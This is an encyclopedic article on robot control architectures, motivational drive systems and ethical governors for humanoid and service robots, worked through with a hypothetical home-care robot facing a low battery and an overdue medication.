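# Ethical Constraints and Motivational Systems in Humanoid and Service Robots

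## Robot control, explicit ethics and the start of the field

Ethical constraints in robotics are machine-readable rules about what a robot must or must not do. Engineers place them in the software that chooses the robot's actions. Researchers have worked on these constraints since the mid-2000s, mainly for robots that share a space with people. These include service robots, which do useful work outside industrial production, and humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape. Most of this research belongs to machine ethics, which studies how machines should behave towards people, whereas the older field of computer ethics studies what people do with their machines.

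Related research studies the motivational system, the part of a robot's software that ranks its goals by internal variables, such as a drive that grows as the battery runs down. Ethics and motivation both affect action selection, the step at which the robot chooses one of its available actions.

### From sensing to acting

A robot's control architecture is the arrangement of software parts that turns sensor readings into motor movements. Until about 1985, most AI researchers built it from three parts. A sensing system turned raw readings into a model of the world, a planner used that model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that information in this "sense-plan-act" design flowed in only one direction, and that nearly all the research went into modelling and planning. This kind of control is deliberative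 because the robot plans before it moves.

Planning is slow, though, and the world may change while the robot computes. A step may also have an unexpected result, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop. According to lecture notes from Stanford University, the part that drove the motors also had no direct access to the sensors, so the whole system reacted slowly.

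In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, introduced the subsumption architecture, the best-known example of reactive control. Simple programs, which Brooks called behaviours, link sensors to motors without plans or a symbolic model of the world, and higher behaviours take charge by overriding the signals of lower ones. Robots of this type moved around the laboratory without collisions while planning robots were still computing, but they soon reached a limit. The most capable, Herbert, was meant to find and fetch soda cans in an office, and Gat knew of no record of it ever completing the task without a fault. A purely reactive robot also has no memory, so if a wall reflects a sonar pulse away from the robot and disappears from the readings, the robot may drive into the wall.

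Around 1990, at least three groups, working more or less independently, developed similar hybrids of planning and reactive control, with three components that run at once. The controller runs fast loops between sensors and motors, such as following a wall or passing through a doorway. The deliberator handles slower work, mainly planning. The sequencer, between them, selects the behaviour that the controller should run at each moment and responds when a behaviour fails. According to Gat, there are three components because each handles time differently: the controller keeps almost no memory, the sequencer records the past, and the deliberator predicts the future. Arkin and MacKenzie, in *Planning to Behave*, defend hybrids on the simpler ground that they combine prior knowledge of the world with reactive control.

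The sequencer handles most of the action selection in such a robot. Modules often conflict, as when one calls for a movement that another rules out, and the designer has to decide which takes priority. *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, a review of four families of architecture, reports that all four had moved towards using a hierarchy for action selection to set such priorities.

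These divisions limit where a designer can put different kinds of ethical checks. Under Gat's rules, the sequencer must not run any computation that is slow compared with changes in the robot's surroundings, which usually excludes search and prediction. A fixed prohibition is quick to check, so it can go in the sequencer or a lower layer. An estimate of who will be worse off in an hour is a prediction, so it belongs in the deliberator, and the robot may change behaviour several times before the estimate is ready. Some designers avoid this delay with an ethical governor, a component that checks a proposed action against constraints just before it reaches the motors. In some newer robots, a single neural network called a vision-language-action model does much of what the separate layers used to do, which leaves fewer obvious places to add an ethical rule.

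### Four kinds of ethical agent

A machine can avoid harm without representing harm. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, based a classification on this point in 2006 and restated it with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

The weakest of Moor's four kinds of ethical agent is the ethical impact agent, any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. His robot example is the camel jockey. Robots ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduces the demand for enslaved boys as riders. The moral effect is large, although nothing in the robot's software needs to concern ethics.

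An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. Moor's examples are cockpit alarms and cash machines. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, gave the example of a robot that stops when it detects a person walking in front of it in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015).

Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and reason with them, and when principles conflict they can work out a resolution that fits the facts. Winfield puts one of his own robots in this class. It simulates the results of each possible next action, then chooses one using rules for minimising harm. He concedes that it has no choice about following those rules and cannot justify its decisions afterwards, and he calls it an "ethical zombie". The classification looks a little generous by Moor's wording, since Moor asks for sensitive judgements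 across a variety of situations and in 2007 still thought explicit ethical robots futuristic. But he also allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and a robot that compares predicted harms is clearly closer to an explicit agent than one that only stops.

Full ethical agents make ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example. No existing robot qualifies, but a fictional one is Andrew, who seeks recognition as a human being in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". Moor advised researchers to aim instead for explicit agents, which he thought were sophisticated enough to be useful and simple enough that someone might build them. The classification is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025),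 for example, reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

Under this scheme, physical safety is mostly implicit ethics. A robot that stops for a pedestrian holds no information about the pedestrian's interests. Its designers considered injuries beforehand and chose a stopping distance, so the robot has nothing to weigh. This works well when designers can foresee the situation and agree on the response, as they usually can when somebody steps into a robot's path. It gives no guidance on whether a robot should keep urging a person who has said no, because there is no collision to prevent and the right answer depends on who the person is and what is at stake.

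Explicit ethical reasoning requires an account of what makes an action right, and two are common. Rule-based ethics, or deontology, judges an action by whether it follows certain duties and prohibitions, even when breaking them would produce a better result. Consequence-based ethics, or consequentialism, judges an action by its outcomes for the people it affects. Winfield finds consequentialism easier to build into a robot because a simulation can estimate consequences. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom he consulted, agreed that his robot was ethical in a limited sense. She thought it could attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

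### Asimov's three laws

The most famous rules for robots come from Asimov's short stories, which he began publishing around 1940. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence as long as this breaks neither of the other two.

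Asimov's Three Laws look like a specification, with three conditions in strict order of priority, but engineers could not implement them as written. The first difficulty is the clause that forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. Moor points out that a robot bought to serve one household might have to leave it and travel the world preventing harm to strangers. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor also imagines a robot personal assistant that interferes with its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk and the First Law makes no allowance for risks that people choose to run.

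Words such as "harm" are also hard to program, because a program needs a test that it can compute from sensor readings, and no sensor measures harm. A bruise is harm, and a missed dose of medicine, an insult or a loss of privacy may be too. People use common sense to tell these apart, and Moor thought computers' lack of it was "probably the most serious objection" to robot ethics. He was writing before large language models, which can supply a good deal of everyday knowledge, but a robot that can describe harm must still be able to recognise it in a real setting, such as a kitchen.

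The First Law also requires more prediction than any robot has time for. To establish that it is not letting anyone come to harm, a robot would have to compare doing nothing with everything else it could do, for every person in reach and for as far ahead as harm might occur. The strict ordering of the laws always gives priority to the higher law, so a trivial risk of harm outweighs an important order. The ordering also does not resolve conflicts within a single law, such as when a robot will harm one of two people whatever it does.

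Moor still valued the robots in Asimov's stories as a picture of what success would look like. They consult principles before they act, which makes them explicit ethical agents.

### The start of the field, 2004 to 2007

The phrase "machine ethics" dates to 1987, when the writer Mitchell Waldrop called for a theory and practice of it in an article that invoked Asimov. Organised research came much later. In January 2004, roboticists, philosophers and others met in Sanremo, Italy, for the First International Symposium on Roboethics. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio introduced the term "roboethics", which chiefly concerns the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Roboethics influenced the early policy documents on robots.

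The second line of work began among AI researchers. In autumn 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics, where researchers met for the first time to discuss how to add an ethical dimension to autonomous systems. Moor published his classification in 2006. In 2007 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson set out a programme for the field in *AI Magazine*, whose goal was to create an explicit ethical agent.

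The Andersons wanted machines to have explicit ethical principles for two main reasons. First, they expected people to demand a justification before trusting a machine's responses, and a machine that has only learned or been given correct responses cannot provide one. Second, principles would guide the machine in situations its programmers had not anticipated. The second reason is strong only if the principles also hold in those new situations, and the Andersons had so far shown an example from only one narrow area of medical ethics. They accepted that a machine's ethics could not be more complete than the ethical theory available to its builders.

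### Humanoid production in 2026

When the Andersons wrote, few people had met a robot that could act on its own. Manufacturers are now building humanoids in quantity, most of them in China. On 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, an official of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, told a press conference that the country had developed over 400 humanoid models and produced more than 40,000 units by the end of June. The government forecast more than 100,000 units for the year, according to Zhang (2026) in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*.

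Zhang's wording leaves it unclear whether the 40,000 is a running total. Global Times (2026) gives it as output for the first half of 2026. An industry report cited in China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) supports that reading, putting Chinese shipments in the same period at over 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total. A separate report gave about 14,400 for all of 2025. China Economic Net warns that neither report disclosed how it counted shipments. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from a difference in counting.

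The totals also give little information about use in homes. UBTECH, one of the larger makers, recorded sales of 1,079 full-size humanoid products and services in 2025, with orders from car makers, other manufacturers, logistics firms and centres that collect training data. A Chinese government programme is testing and deploying robots with AI in more than 300 settings, including household services. The ministry has since proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Robots that help care for people at home are still uncommon, then, but companies and regulators already have to decide how these robots should behave.

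### A low battery and a late medication

In a hypothetical case, a home care robot's battery is low and its user's medication is 30 minutes overdue. The user has already declined the medication once. The robot must choose what to do first: go to its charger, remind the user again, accept the refusal and carry on with other work, or tell a nurse or a relative.

Collision avoidance does not help the robot choose among the options, because the robot can carry out all of them without touching anyone. Asimov's laws do rank them, but oddly. If the delay poses even a slight risk of harm, the First Law requires the robot to act against it, even if the user has told the robot to stop. Recharging falls under the Third Law and comes last, yet a robot with a flat battery can neither repeat the reminder nor call for help.

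Much depends on facts the robot may lack. Whether another hour's delay is dangerous may depend on the medicine. The user may have declined because of nausea, on a doctor's advice, or without understanding the question. The robot may have ten minutes of charge left or two hours, and the charger may be in a room where it cannot hear the user.

Better information would not settle whose decision this is. Moor observes that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, but that the person would probably still be justified in wanting to choose it herself. A missed dose can matter more than a poor meal, which gives designers some reason to let the robot persist or call somebody. However, calling a relative would reveal that the user refused the medication, which the user may not want the relative to know.

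## How motivational systems choose what a robot does next

A motivational system would choose the care robot's next action by turning each need into a number, adjusting the numbers for what the robot can see around it, and giving control to the need with the largest number. Most such systems borrow from biology, above all from homeostasis, the tendency of a living body to keep quantities such as its temperature near a steady level. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a departure from that level creates a drive, a state of tension that pushes an animal to act, and that the animal learns to repeat whatever reduces the drive. A robot needs to keep its battery charged, and designers can also give it a need for company, play or anything else that a program can measure.

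### From a drive to a behaviour

*A biologically inspired architecture for an autonomous and social robot* (Malfaz, Castro-González and colleagues, 2011) describes the motivational system of Maggie, a wheeled robot at Carlos III University of Madrid that plays games, follows people and operates a television. The system monitors a few internal variables, each with an ideal level, and a drive is the gap between a variable's current and ideal levels. Maggie's three drives are energy, loneliness and boredom. Loneliness and boredom rise steadily, loneliness faster because the designers wanted a sociable robot. The energy drive stays flat until the battery runs low and then jumps.

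External cues matter too. People want to eat when they are hungry, but also when somebody puts food in front of them, so the system adds the strength of a cue to the drive:

> If D_i < L_d then M_i = 0
>
> If D_i ≥ L_d then M_i = D_i + w_i  (1)

Here D_i is a drive, w_i is the related external cue, M_i is the resulting motivation, and L_d is the activation level, the threshold a drive must reach to produce any motivation. The designers took inspiration from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, in whose model a strong cue makes up for a weak drive. As printed, the equation allows this only above the threshold, because the motivation is zero below it regardless of the cue.

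On Maggie, every drive has an activation level of 10. A person nearby adds 5 to the social motivation, which depends on loneliness, and 10 to the recreational motivation, which depends on boredom. No cue yet adds to the survival motivation, which depends on energy, though the designers expected the sight of the docking station to do so in a later version.

The largest motivation then becomes dominant. Each has a maximum value, and survival's is the highest, so the need to recharge would dominate if every need went unmet for long enough. If no drive reaches the threshold, no motivation is dominant and Maggie usually goes to its charger.

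Once a motivation is dominant, the robot chooses an action using a table that gives each action a value in each situation. It picks at random among the available actions, but is more likely to pick those with higher values. When survival is dominant, the docking actions score 10 and every action that involves a person, including obeying an order, scores 1. When the social motivation is dominant and somebody has just given an order, "obey" and "disobey" both score 10, so the robot is as likely to refuse as to comply. In the run that Malfaz and colleagues plotted, the robot, Maggie, obeyed twice and disobeyed twice.

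A second equation covers learning. It defines the robot's wellbeing as an ideal value minus the weighted sum of its drives:

> Wb = Wb_ideal − Σ α_i · D_i  (2)

The weights α_i, which the designers call personality factors, set how much each drive matters. In the design, a rise in wellbeing counts as happiness and a fall as sadness, and the robot learns from these as reward and punishment. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation from the rewards that follow. Software agents in a text-based game had already learned this way to walk to food, pick it up and eat it, starting with no knowledge of what food was for. The real robot, Maggie, had neither the emotions nor the learning, so its designers filled in the table of action values by hand, guided by what the software agents had learned. Preliminary experiments on the robot show that the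 mechanism runs, but they do not compare it with a robot that has no drives.

### Thresholds and facial expressions

A robot can check its motivations against separate thresholds instead of acting on whichever is largest. In *Incorporating Motivation in a Hybrid Robot Architecture*, Stoytchev and Arkin gave an office robot four variables between 0 and 1 (curiosity, frustration, homesickness and anger) and never compared them with each other. Most have their own threshold and response. If frustration passes 0.75, the robot drops its current task and asks its planner for another strategy. If homesickness passes 0.76, it returns to its charging station. High anger makes it tell a person to stop pestering it. The variables are added to a hybrid of planning and reactive control like those Gat described, so a motivation can interrupt a plan without including a plan of its own.

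Stoytchev and Arkin tested a robot that fetched faxes. It had no arms, so it had to find someone in the fax room to load the paper onto it. They counted seven successes in ten runs and blamed the three failures on accumulated errors in the robot's estimate of its position. But the robot found a helper in only four runs, and in three it gave up and went home, so the seven successes seem to include three in which no fax arrived. Counting those three is defensible in a test of motivation, since giving up in an empty building is sensible, but someone waiting for a fax would not consider them successes.

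Curiosity determines whether the robot attends to people who clap at it on the way. Each sound it attends to lowers curiosity by 0.015, and curiosity recovers by 0.045 every ten seconds, so a person has to make more than three sounds in ten seconds before the robot starts to lose interest. Losing interest is the only way the robot can put its own goals before a person's wishes. Stoytchev and Arkin doubted that this would be enough in a more complex setting, and left open when a robot should ignore somebody to look after itself.

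In the oldest of the three designs, the robot relies mostly on people to meet its needs. In *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* (1998), Breazeal modelled a robot head at MIT on an infant with a caretaker. The robot has drives for social contact, stimulation, security and rest. Each drive adds activation to the behaviour that would satisfy it, and the behaviour starts when the weighted sum of all its inputs passes a threshold. However strong the social drive is, the robot cannot start playing with people unless someone is there, so it cannot satisfy that drive alone. The drive also influences simulated emotions, which move the robot's eyebrows and ears, and a caretaker who sees distress is likely to respond.

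The drives in Breazeal's robot can be out of balance in two directions. The social drive runs from lonely, through a comfortable middle range, to "asocial", which the robot reaches when somebody moves too much or comes too close to the camera. It then shows displeasure so that the person will back off. If nobody corrects an imbalance, the robot's expression builds to extreme anger, and it eventually goes to sleep, which resets every drive. Maggie's loneliness can fall to zero, but Maggie has no equivalent of the asocial range.

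In Breazeal's early tests, a person supplied the robot's perceptions by moving sliders on a screen. The robot's expressions followed its drives, and a cooperative person could keep those drives in balance. These tests cannot show how people behave in front of a robot that looks upset.

### Learning what to need

Leticia Berto and colleagues at the University of Campinas in Brazil have studied the kind of learning that Maggie lacked. In *Drives and Impulses*, Rossi, Berto and colleagues (2024) report initial experiments in which they trained a simulated humanoid under two motivational systems, one based on enduring needs and the other on impulses that come from temporary needs. The distinction suits the care robot well, because its need for battery power is permanent, while the need to deal with an overdue dose is temporary.

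Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, simulated an agent with a single energy drive on a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations. The battery held up to 50 units, and the desired level was 30. The reward function penalized a shortfall from that level twice as heavily as a surplus of the same size, and the run ended if the battery emptied. Some versions also gave each station a fixed "pleasure" value, unrelated to how much energy it supplied. Agents with a low rate of energy use took pleasure into account. When survival was at risk, the agent ignored it, although nobody had programmed that priority as a rule.

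How far ahead a robot looks also affects what it chooses to do. In *Built to Learn*, a summary of Berto's doctoral research, Berto, Gudwin and Colombini describe a robot with drives for curiosity and survival. When it learned only from immediate effects, it favoured exploring and neglected the charging stations, which shortened its life. When it learned from effects over time, it satisfied both drives more evenly.

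The same research moved on to physical humanoids. Thirty-six people sat across a table of toys from iCub, a child-sized humanoid about a metre tall, and acted as its caregivers. The researchers tested two versions of the robot with the same architecture but different priorities. The "Playful" version put exploration and play first, and the "Social" version put touch and eye contact first. Nobody told the participants how the versions differed. The Playful robot spent more of its time playing, and people touched the Social one more, probably because it seemed needier. According to *Curiosity and Affect-Driven Cognitive Architecture for HRI*, the full paper on the experiment, participants attributed distinct traits to the two versions.

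### The care robot's calculation

To apply the 2011 equations to the care robot, suppose its deficits, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.8 for energy, 0.6 for the medication reminder and 0.3 for company. The charger is in view and the user is in another room. The activation level (0.5) and the strength of the charger cue (0.2) are illustrative.

| Need | Drive D | Cue w | Motivation M |
|---|---|---|---|
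| Energy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Medication reminder | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Company | 0.3 | 0 | 0 (below the threshold) |

Energy scores higher than the reminder, so the robot goes to its charger even though the medication is overdue. Energy would have scored higher without the cue, by 0.8 to 0.6, but seeing the charger widens the gap. If the user then walks in and their presence adds 0.5 to the reminder, the reminder rises to 1.1 and the robot gives it instead. Whether the robot reminds the user therefore depends partly on who is in the room.

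Equation 2 gives a similar result. If all the weights are 1, the three deficits lower wellbeing by 1.7. A full charge would restore 0.8 of that and a successful reminder 0.6. A designer who thinks this is wrong might double the weight of the reminder, so that it restores 1.2. But the weights do not appear in equation 1, so energy would remain the dominant motivation. A robot that learns might gradually find that reminding the user raises wellbeing more, even when energy is dominant. A robot with a hand-filled table, like the real Maggie, would behave as before.

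Neither equation distinguishes the robot's needs from the user's. The result can still be right, because the robot needs battery power to give the reminder. If the charge will last only ten minutes, going to the charger may be the best thing the robot can do for the user, but if it will last two hours, the robot should probably deal with the medicine first. A drive of 0.8 measures the size of the gap, not what will happen if the robot leaves it open for another half hour.

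### Where ethics can enter

A designer can change this outcome by removing actions from the list before the robot picks one. Maggie's software already removes impossible actions, such as following a person when the robot is alone. The same step could exclude forbidden actions, such as leaving for the charger while a dose is overdue and nobody else knows about it. No drive can grow large enough to override a prohibition, but the prohibition does not change the drives themselves. If energy is the dominant drive and every route to the charger is forbidden, the robot needs something else to do, and its battery keeps draining.

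A designer could also add weights to the drives in Equation 1, which has none. The reminder's 0.6 would need a weight above about 1.67 to beat energy at 1.0. With a weight of 2 it reaches 1.2, and it stays ahead until the energy drive rises to its maximum of 1.0, where the charger cue brings the two level. This seems close to what a sensible carer would do, but only because the numbers were chosen to produce that result. Malfaz and colleagues set their cues by trial and note that they could have chosen other values for the effects of actions. Yang's (2023) survey of the field, *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, lists formalising and quantifying motivations among the main challenges for designers.

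Weights and penalties also discourage actions without ruling any out. In *Incremental procedural and sensorimotor learning in cognitive humanoid robots* (2023), for example, a humanoid receives a strong negative reward when it loses its balance. This teaches it to avoid falling but doesn't guarantee that it will never try a movement that makes it fall. The weights may also change after the designer sets them. Romero and Bellas tested a Baxter robot that regulates its own drives as circumstances change, to work better over the long term. If ethical priorities were among those drives, someone would have to exempt them from this adjustment.

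The third possibility is to make an ethical consideration the source of the motivation, so that the robot monitors something about a person and acts when that measure departs from the desired level. Drives can represent more than bodily needs. The iCub in *DAC-h3* (2017), for example, has one drive to acquire knowledge and another to express it. Some designers add simulated guilt, and others replace drives entirely with duties.

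Berto and colleagues came close to testing this idea with two humanoids, Pepper and NAO, in 18 ten-minute experiments. In each experiment, at least one robot could infer its partner's needs, and the researchers set each robot with this ability to put either itself or its partner first. When both robots put themselves first, all their actions served their own needs, even when they knew their partner's. When both could infer needs, ranked their drives the same way and put the other first, about three quarters of one robot's actions and over 95 percent of the other's served the partner. But when their rankings differed, two robots that put each other first still spent all their actions on themselves, because a helper attended to its partner only when its own needs were not critical. A care robot could neglect its user for the same reason, even with a good model of that user.

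The variable that the drive measures also matters. If the reminder drive falls once the robot has spoken, the robot won't ask again after a refusal. But if the drive falls only when the user takes the medicine, a refusal leaves it at 0.6 and rising, and the robot will keep asking. The designer may have intended the drive to express concern for the user's health, but the user would see it as nagging. Another drive that rises each time the robot repeats a request after a refusal could hold the reminder back, and the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give a refusal relative to a missed dose.

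### A drive for company

The care robot's need for company raises an ethical problem that its need for battery power does not. On Maggie, playing with a person or following one sets loneliness to zero. Obeying an order lowers it by 15, and refusing one raises it by 15. Under equation 2, every drop in loneliness raises wellbeing and is therefore a reward. After a short pause, loneliness starts to climb again, and the higher it gets, the greater the reward for the next contact.

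If such a robot learned through Q-learning, it could come to value whatever keeps a person in the room, such as proposing another game when the user gets up to leave. Q-learning also gives credit to actions that lead to a reward later, and the robot can earn these rewards only while somebody is there. Neither equation has a term for whether the user wants to stay. Following the user is the clearest case, because following someone who walks away to be alone satisfies the drive just as well as following someone who invited the robot along. Maggie did not learn, so it could not have picked up such habits, but its hand-filled table already gives following the top score when the robot is lonely and somebody is near.

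People may make it easier for a robot to satisfy its drives. The participants who touched the needier-looking iCub more often were responding to a priority that the researchers had set. Breazeal intended something similar, and wrote that her robot would learn to "manipulate the caretaker" into satisfying its drives. She wanted the robot to learn communication skills from a person, much as an infant does. For someone who lives alone, the same mechanism could create an attachment that does more to satisfy the robot's drives than to benefit the person. A Chinese rule now addresses attachment as a design objective.

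Leaving the drive out would avoid the problem, but the robot may then never start a conversation. Breazeal's two-sided drive is a partial remedy because it can lead the robot to withdraw, but it does so when the robot is overstimulated, and a quiet user could want to stop long before then. A designer could instead count a visit as complete when the person ends it, so that a goodbye would lower the drive as much as another game would.

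## Checking each action before the robot carries it out

An ethical governor acts later than the drives, after the robot has chosen an action. It can block that action, but it does not change the drives or the planner.

Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, credit the earliest practical proposal to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His laboratory designed this "ethical governor" to keep armed military robots within the laws of war, with funding from the US Army Research Office. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, trace the name to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine running within safe limits. The military setting, though remote from home robots, had one advantage. Governments had already written down much of what soldiers must and must not do, so the laboratory could take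 its constraints from legal texts instead of inventing them.

### From a proposed action to permission

The process starts when the robot's controller proposes an action. The governor turns sensor readings and anything else the robot has learned about the situation into short true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It rebuilds these statements for every new proposal.

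Next, the governor fetches the active constraints from memory. Each constraint is a record with seven fields, three of which determine the outcome: the type (prohibition or obligation), a flag for whether the constraint is active, and the logical form, a formula built from the true-or-false statements. A classification field sets the order in which the governor checks the constraints. The origin field and the two descriptions, one short and one full, explain to people why the robot held back. One of the laboratory's examples is a prohibition on attacking cultural property. Its origin is the laws of war, and its formula is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

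The governor tests the prohibitions first. If the formula of even one is true, it blocks the action. If all are false, it turns to the obligations, and at least one of those has to be true. Communications of the ACM describes the second test as a check for a "human-generated obligation", so a robot that would break no rule still may not fire unless people have given it a reason to. Leaving aside a last check on how much force is proportionate, the procedure comes down to this:

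> G(ρ) = ρ if every active prohibition is false and at least one active obligation is true
>
> G(ρ) = ∅ otherwise  (3)

Here ρ is the proposed action, G(ρ) is what reaches the motors, and ∅ is the null response, in which the robot does not carry out the action. The design also allows the governor to substitute an acceptable alternative. The published algorithm contains only one such alternative, which its designers wrote by hand. If the enemy is wounded or has surrendered, the robot calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.

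The governor blocks an action by sending a suppression message to a gateway between the controller and the motors. It also alerts the human operator and reports the failed constraint to the planner, which can then look for another action.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone. The drone had permission to attack enemy soldiers inside marked zones, and in one zone it found a group of them at a funeral in a cemetery. The laboratory had set the controller to propose an attack on any enemy it identified, so only the governor could provide restraint. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which made the formula true, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason. The test shows that the logic runs as intended, but it is weak evidence about real robots because the scenario supplied facts that a real drone would have to work out from its sensors. Winfield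 and colleagues note that the laboratory did not test the governor on real robots.

The design assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings accurately. Arkin and colleagues admitted that the necessary target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to do better than soldiers eventually. If the robot's certainty about a target is below a set level, it may not attack, but it can move to get a better view. A fact that the robot has missed is harder to deal with. If the governor has no information that the field below is a cemetery, the prohibition evaluates as false and no longer blocks the attack.

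### A constraint for the care robot

Arkin and colleagues believed that the design would also suit homes and healthcare. Arkin repeated this in a 2017 interview with Robohub, while adding that his laboratory had yet to look at service robots in the traditional sense. The care robot with the low battery and the overdue medication gives a way to try the idea out. A designer might write this constraint for it:

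| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Care plan agreed by the user and a nurse |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | No recharging during an unreported missed dose |
| Full description | The robot must not leave for its charger while a dose is overdue and nobody else has heard about it |
| Classification | User's health |
| Logical form | ActionIsGoToCharger AND DoseOverdue AND NOT SomeoneInformed |

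In the earlier calculation, energy outranked the reminder, 1.0 to 0.6, so the controller proposes going to the charger. The governor compares the clock with the medicine dispenser's log and finds the dose 30 minutes overdue. The robot's call record shows no message to a nurse or relative. All three parts of the formula are true, so the governor blocks the action and the robot stays where it is.

A moment later the controller proposes the charger again, because energy is still the largest motivation, and the governor blocks it again. The constraint doesn't specify a better action. If the planner has no other plan, the robot stands in the room until its battery is flat, even though the governor has applied its rule correctly every time.

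Holding fire is usually a safe default for an armed robot, which is probably why the military design could work with so little guidance about alternatives. Care work has no such default, because a robot that does nothing about a missed dose may be doing harm.

Adding an obligation would not solve this under the original algorithm, because the governor consults obligations only to decide whether a proposed action may go ahead. An obligation to call the nurse when a dose is an hour late would have no effect until the controller proposed a call. The second test in equation 3 is also a problem because it requires an obligation for every action, so the robot could never offer a game or start a conversation. A home version would have to drop that test or keep it only for a few serious actions, such as restraining someone.

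Reporting the failed constraint to the planner is a more promising way to get the robot unstuck, but it could compromise the user's privacy. The planner can search for a way to make the formula false, and the quickest may be to call a relative, since the robot may recharge once someone else knows about the dose. But the call would disclose the user's refusal, perhaps against their wishes, just so that the robot could recharge. A second prohibition, on sharing health information without consent, would prevent this but could leave the robot stuck again. A simulation-based ethical layer compares several possible actions, whereas the governor judges one at a time.

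Arkin and colleagues saw that healthcare would need a richer logic than the ordinary predicate logic they used for the laws of war. They thought deontic logic, which has special operators for obligation and permission, would suit it better. In their governor, "obligation" is only a label on a formula. The software cannot work out what the robot ought to do when two obligations conflict, or after it has failed to meet one.

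Even a better logic would depend on the statements it receives. If the user takes the tablet from another packet, the dispenser's log is wrong and the robot stays away from its charger needlessly. Winfield and colleagues point out that judging risk is difficult even in controlled surroundings, because a frail person is in more danger than a fit one and the presence of a nurse changes the situation for a care robot. A designer would have to turn each of these factors into a statement the robot can check.

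### A governor that watches two people

The laboratory's move into healthcare changed what the governor monitors. Arkin's *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease using Robot co-Mediators* describes a five-year project that reuses the ethical architecture developed for the military. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, which leaves them with a blank expression whatever they feel. Their caregivers may misread them, and the relationship can deteriorate. The project aimed to build a robot that sits with the patient and caregiver and protects their dignity.

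Shim and Arkin published the design in 2015 in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. While the military governor checks the robot's own actions and mostly stops them, the new one monitors a conversation between two people, and the robot does nothing unless one of them breaks a rule. They therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules and added a field called the response output, which links each rule to things the robot can say or do. A separate component, the ethical adaptor, handles subtler mismatches between a patient's shame and a caregiver's empathy.

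There are six rules:

| Rule | Type | Trigger | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays a set amount above its average for a set time | "Let's calm down now" |
| Foul language | Prohibition | The patient's offensive words pass a set number | As for yelling |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from sounds such as "uh-huh" | As for yelling |
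| Quiet or withdrawn | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays below a set level for too long | A question about how the patient feels, or a joke |
| Staying | Obligation | The seat sensor registers nobody for too long | A request to come back |
| Safety | Obligation | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or caregiver | A request to stop |

To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes as a baseline. This allows for people who are naturally loud, but a patient who arrives shouting sets a high baseline. The time limit on the empty seat prevents a false alarm when somebody only shifts position. For safety, the system compares what is happening with a list of risks drawn from the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions.

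Several rules may apply at once, so an expert ranks them in advance, with safety first. If two rules of equal rank apply, the robot picks one at random. It speaks one sentence from the highest-ranked response and may add gestures from lower-ranked ones if they do not need the same motors. The robot also records what it has tried. If a violation continues after an intervention, the governor treats that intervention as ineffective and drops it. This would stop the robot from repeating one sentence endlessly, but it is crude. The safety response contains only one sentence, so applying the filter strictly could leave the robot with nothing to say while the danger continues.

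This design specifies what the robot should do after an action is blocked, because each rule comes with its own response. However, someone has to anticipate every situation and write a response for it. Shim and Arkin said that designers could add rules, and they chose these six partly because a robot could detect when they apply.

The rules are also lopsided. Their stated aim is to protect the dignity of both people, yet five of the six apply only to what the patient does, and the sixth mentions the caregiver only as someone who might be at risk. A caregiver could shout at a patient or talk over one without triggering any rule. The rule about staying treats it as the patient's duty to remain until the session ends. A patient who walks out may be avoiding something difficult, as Shim and Arkin assume, but may also simply have decided to leave, in which case a robot that asks the patient to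 come back is siding with the caregiver.

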